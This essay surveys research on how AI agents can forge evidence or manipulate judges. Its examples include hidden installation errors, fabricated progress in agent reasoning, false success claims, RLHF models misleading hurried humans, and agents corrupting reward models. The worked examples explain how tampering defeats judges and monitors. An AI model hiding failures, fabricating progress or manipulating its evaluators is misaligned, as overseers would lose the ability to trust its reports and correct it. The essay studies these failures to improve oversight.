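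More sensors cannot help against some kinds of tampering. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that replace the objects in a room with replicas and make the replicas behave like the originals when tested. If someone broke a replica egg, the machines would make the cracking sound and produce a yolk. The organisation chose a far-fetched example because it wants methods that work in the worst case. It claims only that such failures are possible, and accepts that held-out sensors may work as hoped in practice.

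### When two outcomes leave the same evidence

The prize results include a simpler example. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. The camera records it moving until the tenth attempt, when it goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between one frame and the next. The theft is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, but the footage is now identical to that of an undisturbed room.

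No judge who sees only this footage can do better than the human simulator. If a good outcome and a bad one produce the same evidence, even a superhuman expert must give both the same verdict, so one of them is wrong. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help, because the judge would still pass both outcomes with the same probability.

The direct translator avoids the problem because it draws on different evidence, the predictor's internal state. Using it changes the evidence as much as it changes the judge. Researchers have begun to test methods of this kind on models in which they have planted secrets. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that these models were not built to resist the methods, so success in the tests may not carry over to a model that hides what it knows.

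The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that if a verdict depends on the outcome only through the evidence, the verdict cannot carry more information about the outcome than the evidence does. Processing a photograph can preserve or lose the information it contains about the outcome, but cannot add to it.

Real forgeries are usually imperfect or cover only some cases, so it helps to measure how much the evidence after a good outcome differs from the evidence after a bad one. The usual measure is total variation distance. To calculate it, the absolute difference between the probabilities of each possible piece of evidence after the two outcomes is summed over all the evidence, and the total is halved. The distance is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution after both outcomes and 1 if no piece of evidence can follow both.

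Besides false positives, a judge can make false negatives by failing good work. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) proves that the two error rates can't add up to less than 1 minus the total variation distance. A judge reaches this minimum by choosing whichever outcome makes the evidence more likely. At a distance of 0, the rates add up to at least 1, which a judge could match by passing everything without looking.

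### What forgery does to the best possible judge

The cleaning robot example shows how quickly this limit starts to matter. Suppose 60% of rooms are clean when the robot reports that it has finished. A genuine photograph looks clean for 95% of the clean rooms and 5% of the dirty ones. The robot forges photographs for a fraction f of the dirty rooms, and the forgeries have the same distribution as genuine photographs of clean rooms. The judge knows all these figures but sees only the photograph.

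When one outcome is commoner than the other, the judge should take that into account too. Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, give the standard formula for the lowest possible error:

lowest error = Σₓ min{π P(x), (1 − π) Q(x)}

Here π is the share of rooms that are clean, P(x) is the probability that a clean room yields photograph x, and Q(x) is the same probability for a dirty room. For each photograph, the best judge picks the more probable state of the room and is wrong whenever the room is in the other state.

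When f = 0.5, half the dirty rooms now look clean, because 5% of their honest photographs and 95% of their forged ones look clean. Out of 100 rooms, 57 are clean and look clean, 20 are dirty and look clean, 3 are clean and look dirty, and 20 are dirty and look dirty. The best judge passes the rooms that look clean and fails the rest, so it makes 20 + 3 = 23 errors.

| Dirty rooms forged (f) | Dirty rooms that look clean | Total variation distance | Lowest possible error |
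|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.45 | 23% |
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 40% |

When the robot forges every dirty room's photograph, the photographs carry no information about which rooms are dirty. Because most rooms are clean, the best judge passes every room, even those that look dirty, and is wrong about all 40 dirty ones. A judge who didn't know about the forgeries and believed the photographs would make 41 errors, so knowing about forgeries this good prevents one error in a hundred rooms.

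### Forgeries that leave traces

These figures are for flawless forgeries. Suppose instead that 80% of the forgeries have a visible edge that never appears in an honest photograph. The old judge missed this edge, but a sharper judge always notices it. With f still at 0.5, about 5 dirty rooms in every 100 get through instead of 20, and the lowest possible error falls from 23% to about 8%.

The robot also has less incentive to forge. Forging raised a dirty room's chance of passing from 5% to 95% with the old judge, but raises it only to 19% with the sharper one. If the effort of preparing a forgery offsets a fifth of the reward for a pass, the robot should stop forging. It could instead learn to make better forgeries, since training rewards the ones without an edge, but those will usually take more work.

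Extra photographs can also help. Tulsiani shows that the error of the best test shrinks exponentially with the number of independent samples, as long as the two distributions differ at all. If they are identical, more samples don't help. If each photograph of a forged scene has a 10% chance of showing the edge, 22 independent photographs will all miss it less than 10% of the time. But the photographs must be independent, and if a picture's edge is hidden from a fixed camera in one shot, it will probably be hidden in all of them.

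This is a serious objection to the strong form of the claim, because a sharper judge can greatly reduce the incentive to tamper without any change to the camera.

### A judge who expects forgery

A judge who cannot detect forgeries can still become suspicious of good-looking photographs. How suspicious the judge should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly passing a dirty room is three times as bad as wrongly failing a clean one, the judge should pass a room only when the probability that it is clean is at least 0.75.

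At f = 0.5, 57 of the 77 rooms that look clean are clean, a probability of 0.74. This is slightly too low to justify passing them, so the best judge fails every room. With a penalty of 1 for each clean room failed and 3 for each dirty room passed, failing every room gives a total penalty of 60 per 100 rooms, while trusting the photographs would give 63.

Forging no longer gets the robot a better verdict, so it has no incentive to tamper, even though its forgeries are still perfect. This also counts against the strong form, but the remedy is poor because cleaning doesn't improve the verdict either. Since the verdict is the same whatever the robot does, training on it cannot teach the robot to clean.

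The threat of blanket rejection might deter forgery even if the judge never carries it out, but the robot can keep its forging just below the rate that would trigger blanket rejection, which in this example is about 47% of dirty rooms. The judge then still does better by trusting the photographs, and the robot gets 76% of rooms passed, compared with 59% if it never forges. If a period of blanket rejection does lead the robot to stop forging, clean-looking photographs become reliable again, so the judge has good reason to accept them and the robot can again gain by forging.

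The judge also has to know how common forgery is, which it can't learn from the photographs alone. If 77% of rooms look clean, the robot may be forging the photographs of half the dirty rooms, or it may have cleaned more rooms. Someone has to visit some of the rooms to find out which, and those visits are a separate evidence channel.

Scepticism works better when the judge can also spot traces of tampering. For the sharper judge in the previous example, if a photograph looks clean and shows no edge, the probability that the room is clean is 0.92. Even a judge who requires a probability of 0.75 can pass that photograph, so honest cleaning is worthwhile again.

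The strong form of the claim therefore holds when a model gets better only at predicting a person's verdicts, because the incentive to forge evidence stays as strong as it was with that person. Only the weaker form holds for a judge who is better than the person at reading evidence or allowing for deception. Such a judge can weaken the incentive to forge, and sometimes remove it, but can reliably reward honest work only to the extent that the evidence still distinguishes it from forgery.

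## What is proved about judges who see only part of the outcome

An agent trained on a judge's verdicts can benefit from whatever the judge does not see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves consequences of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the agent trains on a reward function learned from people's comparisons of its attempts.

The human in their model has sound preferences, and nobody tampers with them. But the human sees only observations, such as a log file, while the agent acts on the full state of the world. From the observations o, the human forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states s that might lie behind them. The return G(s) is the total reward of a sequence by the human's own standards, and V(o) is the average return under the human's belief. The human is "Boltzmann-rational",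 which means that the larger the apparent difference between two attempts, the more reliably the human picks the one that seems better:

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(o) − V(o′)]))

Here β sets how consistent the human is. Real people are less orderly than this assumes, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

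### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

If the human saw everything, enough comparisons would determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. An ordinary RLHF learner assumes the human saw everything. When that is false, it learns V instead of G, and so resembles the human simulator in the vault. The agent then maximises J_obs, the average of how good its behaviour looks, instead of J, the average of how good that behaviour is.

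For any sequence of states, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error E⁻ is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaged over everything a policy does, they satisfy

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and is truly worse. Neither definition requires intent on the agent's part. Overjustification is a failure even though the human ends up better informed, because the agent can give up too much to provide the information. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done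 and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and would not have selected the truly optimal one, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal policy. This follows from the equation, because the selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ lower, which is overjustification, or both.

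### A hidden installation error

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The human reads only the log, and the agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages. The user loses 1 point more from a hidden failure than from a visible one.

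If the agent installs CUDA successfully, the log shows a message whether or not the agent hides errors. The log shows no message about CUDA if the agent hides a failed attempt or stops after installing the drivers. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, and a human who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The human then values that log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. The human values a visible failure at −4, so a failed attempt looks better to them when the agent hides it.

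The table gives each policy's average return in this case and in a second case, where the attempt succeeds only 10% of the time and the human is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers | True, 50% success | Apparent, 50% suspicion | True, 10% success | Apparent, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
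| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects a policy that hides the error message, which is deceptive inflation. The human overrates a failed run because evidence is missing, and restoring the message would lower the rating from −2 to −4.

A more suspicious human would help here. Once the suspicion passes 5/6, silence looks worse than a visible failure, and the agent logs its errors. But suspicion does harm in the second case. The agent should stop after the drivers, yet stopping now looks like a cover-up, so RLHF selects an attempt that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that the agent hid nothing. This is overjustification, and the user loses 3.5 points from it. No other level of suspicion would fix this, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a better one, so making the attempt and hiding any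 failure always looks better than stopping.

The paper's other example concerns trust. An agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library. The default log records only errors, so it shows nothing when an installation succeeds. Verbose logging records successes too, but it loses the agent 1 point because the user dislikes the clutter. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1, and half of attempts succeed. The best policy is to try with default logging. If the human thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a log with no mention of NumPy means it was installed, the agent appears to do better by stopping after Python, because it gets credit for NumPy without trying. Below 30%, it appears to do better by using verbose logging to show when it succeeds. The ordinary learner never arrives at the best policy, whatever the human's level of trust.

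These results assume that the human's belief stays fixed while the agent adapts. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between J_obs and J vanishes if the human knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic. It is also odd, because such a human could grade the policy correctly without looking at any observations.

### What feedback can still reveal

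The second half of the paper keeps the same human and improves the learner. Suppose the learner knows what the human could see and what the human believed on seeing it. It can then search for a return function that, averaged over those beliefs, reproduces the human's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that every return function that fits differs from the true one by a constant plus a member of a set they call the ambiguity:

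ambiguity = ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

The set im **Γ** contains every return function that comes from adding up rewards for individual states. The set ker **B** contains every function whose average is zero under each belief the human might form. Adding a function that is in both sets to the human's return function would never change the human's choices, so no amount of feedback can detect the difference. If zero is the only function in both sets, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

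There is no ambiguity in the NumPy example, even though a quiet success and an agent that stopped after Python produce the same silent log. The learner can work out the value of stopping from logs that the human reads without any doubt. Comparing an agent that does nothing with one that visibly fails to install NumPy shows that failure lowers the value by 1 point. Adding that point to the value of "Python, then a visible failure" gives the value of "Python, then stop". If the human is 90% sure that silence means success, the silent log will be worth 4.5 points more than "Python, then stop", and dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives the right value for NumPy, 5.

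In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent switched off its error messages, so the human's choices reveal only an average of the returns in the two cases. If the human thinks the two cases equally likely, a return function that gives 20 points for success with error messages switched off and 0 for ordinary success fits the feedback just as well as the true one, which gives 10 for each. An agent trained on the false function would switch off its error messages every time.

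The two cases differ in whether the pieces of a doubtful history also appear in histories that the human can identify. The pieces of "Python, then stop" do, but the two kinds of CUDA success appear only in logs that the human cannot tell apart.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human who compared 28 pairs of trajectories, in two settings of each example. The ordinary learner chose a suboptimal policy in all four. The learner that knew the human's beliefs chose the optimal policy in three, but still hid errors in the fourth, the CUDA case with 50% success. The other CUDA case was ambiguous too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. The dependable improvement is therefore in the NumPy settings, where the theory predicts it. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but their environments have only a handful of states, so they give little evidence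 of how well the method would work on real software.

The learner also needs an accurate model of the human's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the size of the effect depends on the case. If the learner assumes the human is 80% sure of success when the human is 90% sure, it values NumPy at 5.6 points instead of 5. If it assumes 5% when the human is 10% sure, it values NumPy at 10 points.

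### Why this is not a better judge

Both learners had the same simulated human, logs and choices. The second learner did better because it attributed each choice to what the human believed had happened. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, at least if it means that nothing learned about the judge can reduce the incentive to tamper. Predicting the human's verdicts more accurately would not have helped, because the ordinary learner's mistake was to treat those verdicts as descriptions of the true outcome. The useful knowledge was about the evidence channel and how the human interpreted it.

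In the cleaning example, an inspector approves a photograph of a picture of a clean room, mistaking the picture for the floor. A learner whose model includes both the picture and the mistake infers that the inspector likes clean floors, so it gives the robot no reward for the picture.

This procedure produces a reward function that scores states, not observations, so the training system must have access to states that the human never saw. Belief-based rewards have a similar requirement. It is easy to meet when the human reads a summary and the system keeps a record of every command the agent ran. If the agent's deception also makes the training system's own records false, modelling the human's beliefs offers no protection.

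### Weaker assumptions about what people believe

People don't form a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer, and an engineer couldn't write those probabilities down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead use beliefs about features, the few properties of an outcome that the human cares about. The return is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the human's feedback is a sum with the same weights over the features the human believes are present. Their main analysis also makes the simplifying assumption that the human can state a value for each observation directly.

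They illustrate the result with code review, where the features that matter are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A reviewer rates four pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability that the reviewer misses. The reviewer believes that none of the four is vulnerable, so the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. Even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly. If the reviewer also rates a fifth piece of code and notices its vulnerability, the difference between its rating and that of an otherwise identical piece that seemed safe gives the weight of a vulnerability, which removes the ambiguity. The reviewer still misses the first vulnerability, but the learner can correct that rating because it knows about the oversight.

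In general, the feedback is sufficient if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features the reviewer believes are present in the observations. The feedback can therefore be sufficient even when the reviewer makes mistakes, provided that the learner knows what those mistakes are and the reviewer recognises each important feature somewhere in the observations.

Lang and Forré also drop the requirement that the learner know the human's beliefs exactly. The learner only needs a model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, it yields the correct return function. But a more flexible model can leave more ambiguity. In their example, a human watches a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid, but sees the grid only from below and cannot tell some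 positions from their mirror images. A model that gives every position its own reward might reward pressing in one position and penalise it in the mirror image, and the human's feedback would never expose the error. Requiring mirror-image positions to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose building covering models out of large pretrained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

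Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor without using a belief model. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and writes either an accusation or an all-clear. A fixed verifier checks this report against the record, and the agent loses reward for each accusation the verifier confirms. They prove that at every equilibrium the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive, provided that the verifier is perfect, some truly optimal policy involves no deception, and the penalty exceeds whatever an agent gains by looking better than it is. The result still holds with limited verifier errors if the penalty remains large enough.

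In role-playing tests on three small language models, this method brought the rate of deception below 10%, compared with 22% to 97% with an untrained monitor that read the same record. A better judge can evidently reduce deception greatly when the evidence contains it. The method assumes that the judge has this evidence, since the monitor sees the whole record and the agent cannot edit it.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

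An agent in RLHF hides errors because its reward depends on the human's opinion. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that wanted exactly what the human wants would ever hide anything. In an assistance game, the human and the AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it. In the partially observable version, each may also see things that the other does not.

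Under one definition, an action interferes with observations if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the reverse.

Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human should skip the experiment and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation and gains half a point on average, so the assistant turns logging on and reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private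 information never needs to interfere, as long as the human also plays optimally. They also found three situations in which an assistant may need to interfere.

The assistant may know something it cannot tell the user. For example, a user might ask for a list of available CUDA versions when only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. If the assistant can only edit the list, its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions. An instant and perfectly clear message to the user would make this unnecessary, but real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

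An assistant may interfere with what a user sees in order to learn what the user wants. For example, a user is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine. The user's choice reveals a strong preference that the assistant will need to know for later jobs, but the trick sacrifices a weaker preference about the brand of processor. If the user and the assistant could communicate openly with each other, the assistant would not need to do this.

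A user who makes mistakes can do better with less information. For example, a command might have two flags, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives both values, while a short summary only identifies the better flag, leaving its expected value at 4. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 averages 3.93 points with the summary but 3.86 with the manual, because a user who knows the difference is only 1 point picks the worse flag fairly often.

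Interference has drawbacks even when the assistant means well. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each with one quality visible to the human and another that the assistant might see. The assistant could blank out products before the human chose. When it had no private information, each product it blanked out lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was worth blanking out, until doing so removed too much of the information that only the human could see. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by blanking out all but one product.

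Deleting an error message and deleting an incompatible version both fit the definition of interference, so the definition alone cannot separate tampering from helpful filtering. Telling the human the agent's rule helps distinguish them. A user who knows that the assistant deletes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. A user who knows that the agent hides every failed installation will read silence as failure and value it at −5, below the −4 for a visible failure, so the agent no longer benefits from hiding failures.

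The altered choice of computers is harder to classify, because it shows the user something false for the user's own benefit. Emmons and colleagues don't call any of these cases "deception", since a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

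## Experiments that leave the evidence alone and work on the judge

The people in those models made mistakes mostly because they could not see everything that had happened. In other experiments, the judge can see the facts but is manipulated through what the agent writes about its work or through the data the judge learns from. These experiments test the first half of the strong claim, that a better judge fixes judge manipulation.

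### Rewriting the reasoning and keeping the screenshots

*Gaming the Judge* used records of AI agents doing tasks on websites, such as booking a room or finding shoes in a certain size. For each step, the record holds a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and the action it took. A judge model reads the whole record and answers "success" or "failure". The experimenters took 800 records covering 659 tasks and had a language model rewrite the reasoning, but kept every screenshot and action the same. Nine judge models, all able to read images, then judged both versions of the records.

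In one task, the user wanted a hot spring package in the Japanese city of Beppu starting on 30 March. The agent clicked on 31 March, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run for that reason. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. The judge then passed the run, although the click on 31 March was still in the record.

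The experimenters tried five kinds of rewriting. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident or careful. The confident style typically raised the rate of false positives by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the careful style had a smaller effect. The other three added misleading content: progress that never happened, invented faults in the website, or a subtly different version of the task. Fabricated progress had the largest effect and produced the rises for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V mentioned earlier.

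The experimenters then warned the judges to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. The table shows the effect for four of the nine judges. Its last column gives the share of real successes that each judge passed when given the original reasoning and no warning.

| Judge | Failed runs passed, original reasoning | Rise with fabricated progress | Rise after a warning | Real successes passed |
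|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 points | 32 points | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 points | 18 points | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points | 84% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points | 80% |

The agent's narration of what it did is part of the evidence, but falsifying it counts as judge manipulation here because the screenshots and actions still showed the truth. A sound judge with the same record would mark the run as failed. Some evidence suggests that such a judge was possible. For 500 of the records, the experimenters took the correct verdicts from GPT-5, which read the records before the rewriting. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 agreed every time with a person who worked only from the task, the actions and the screenshots. The other models' scores on this sample imply that it contained at most four successes, so the check mostly covers failures, which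 are the only runs that can produce false positives.

Fabricated claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points when the experimenters replaced the screenshots with written captions, so misreading images explains only part of the problem.

Extra computing time helped a little. One method takes many verdicts from the same judge and goes with the majority. Fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate, usually 29%, by about 93% in relative terms with 4 verdicts and about 84% with 32, an improvement of less than three percentage points. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but most of the votes here made the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 gained more from reasoning for longer. The relative rise in its false positives fell from roughly 36% to 22% as its reasoning allowance grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

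These defences also made judges reject good work. Strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning, cut the share of real successes that judges passed by 10 to 20 percentage points. The reasoning often helps a judge understand what a click was for, so ignoring it puts an honest agent at a disadvantage. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling real progress from fake.

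Choosing a different judge helped more. Of every 100 failed runs with fabricated progress, GPT-4o passed about 56 and o4-mini about 14. o4-mini also passed fewer real successes, 80 in 100 against GPT-4o's 92, but that loss is small compared with the gain. Ordinary accuracy would not have identified the more robust judges, though. GPT-4o, GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored about 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of real successes found, yet fabricated progress misled Claude far less than the other two.

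No agent in this experiment learned to manipulate a judge. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the experimenters told one live agent to report problems plainly and another to sound confident and play them down. Both succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o, as judge, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 23 percentage points. An agent could therefore gain from such a style, but the test doesn't show how readily training would produce it.

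### False claims that agents made by themselves

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false reports that nobody had planted. The main data were 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents change bookings, issue refunds and fix phone problems. A program checks the final state against what the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those they claimed success at the end.

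Advani tested five judge models, each with five different prompts, on a sample of 295 conversations. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim of success as more likely to be a failure than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. With the complete conversation and the full task specification, including a list of the expected actions, it scored 0.63.

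Much simpler programs did better than the judges on the same kind of record. Advani trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words, and they scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. The records therefore contained a usable signal that the judges missed. A company that reviewed the most suspicious 10% of conversations would find 72% of the false claims with a classifier and 13% with the best judge, although half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

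The judges seem to have relied too much on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored conversations with assertive endings 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than those with an admission of failure. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite honest closing messages as confident claims of success and left the rest of each conversation unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

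The classifiers' advantage is harder to interpret than it looks, because the labels may be circular. Advani found the false claims by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and then trained classifiers on text that included those messages. A classifier could score well by rediscovering the search rule, and both phrases are indeed among its most useful features. Advani acknowledges this worry and offers three checks:

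- Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the score by only 0.001, but other phrases with much the same meaning remained.
- A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw nothing else. This is a better check because it removes the text that supplied the label.
- A second benchmark, AppWorld, has labels that do not depend on the agent's wording. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, and the classifier reads only the sequence of commands they sent. It scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

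The AppWorld result resolves the worry about wording, but it doesn't show that the judges were poor. The test compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. The judges had to say whether the task was complete. Because every run had failed, a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

The mix of conversations may also have helped the classifiers on tau2-bench. Phone support made up 44% of the real successes but only 15 of the 616 false claims, so a program that only recognised phone support would score about 0.71. This can't be the whole explanation, since a classifier still scored 0.83 on the judges' sample, which Advani had balanced across the three kinds of service. But classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, averaged between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly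 above the best judge.

The judges had more to go on than word counts. They were given the list of expected actions, and a careful reader could have caught many false claims by comparing it with what the agent did. However, Advani cut long tool results to 300 characters when preparing records for the classifiers. If the judges read the same shortened records, they were missing some of the decisive details, and their mistakes were partly due to the evidence.

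### People with three minutes to decide

Human judges have the same weakness when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

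Training made the models more convincing but barely more correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the judges' false positive rate rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase, since the readers used their full three minutes on answers from before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

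The passage contained the answer, which readers without a time limit had established, so a better judge could have reached it from the same evidence. The trained model offered invented statistics, selective quotations and more coherent arguments than it had before training. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

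In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models against an imitation of a human judge. They had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Training on it produced programs that fooled people more often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and their wrong answers misled people far less.

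Later work has weakened the study's claim that standard training produces this behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have checked its answers against the passage.

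Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still did not rise while accuracy fell. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

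They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with human judges. The programming result may be sounder, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers limited information a realistic feature of human evaluation, not a bug.

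The reading experiment therefore contains both kinds of failure. In training, the reward model lacked the evidence it needed, so the agent learned to sound plausible. In the test, people had the evidence but too little time, and plausible answers misled them too. The experiment's false-positive rates are good evidence that hurried people are easy to mislead, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead them.

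### When the agent supplies the judge's training data

In RLHF, the model being trained influences the reward model that judges it, because it writes the answers that people compare. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how this influence can corrupt the reward model even when every human comparison is reasonable. Such corruption is a form of feedback tampering.

The experimenters first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to link the quality of its answers with a harmless quirk. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters, and the experimenters paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst.

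In 41% of the pairs, only the winning answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the losing answer did. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1%. The raters were choosing quality, and GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But the comparisons recorded only which answer won, not why. The reward model trained on them preferred the answer with "AI" in 77% of pairs with similar content, and reinforcement learning against it raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%.

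The experimenters tried replacing the corrupted judge with each of four outside reward models. These models had learned nothing from this agent and preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. For each prompt, the agent wrote up to 16 answers and the outside model picked the best. The share of answers mentioning "AI" still rose, because the agent's better answers were the ones that contained the word.

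A sound judge would also have picked those answers, and nothing about them was hidden. The problem was the choice of answers the agent offered, so neither a new judge nor better evidence would have helped as long as the judge was asked only about quality. A judge told to penalise the quirk could do so, but someone would first have to think of giving that instruction. The same method also amplified traits that matter more, including brand promotion, sexist claims and a tendency towards self-preservation.

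A new judge is more useful when the agent has no such habit. Training two ordinary models against the corrupted reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. When an outside reward model chose among the same two models' answers, the share fell slightly as the number of answers grew from 4 to 16. The comparison is imperfect because choosing among answers is a milder form of optimisation than training, but it suggests that a judge the agent has not influenced can fix this part of the problem.

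Reward models designed to resist manipulation gave mixed results. Two of the three tested, InfoRM and RRM, held the share of answers mentioning "AI" to at most 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them gave better answers than the original model only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, WARM, that figure was over 90%, but the share of answers mentioning "AI" reached 100%. Collecting new comparisons after each round of training suppressed the mentions of "AI" by the fifth round, but again lowered the quality of the answers.

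The effect depends on a link between answer quality and the unwanted trait. With a weak link, picking the best of 16 answers raised the share mentioning "AI" from 11% to 33%, but with almost no link the share did not rise. The experimenters created the link deliberately, and *Alignment Tampering* does not settle whether a link strong enough to matter arises in normal training.

### What better judges bought

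When the evidence was sound, better judges prevented many false positives, but no measure tested in these experiments made manipulation harmless. The first half of the strong claim is therefore right that better judges help, but it overstates how much.

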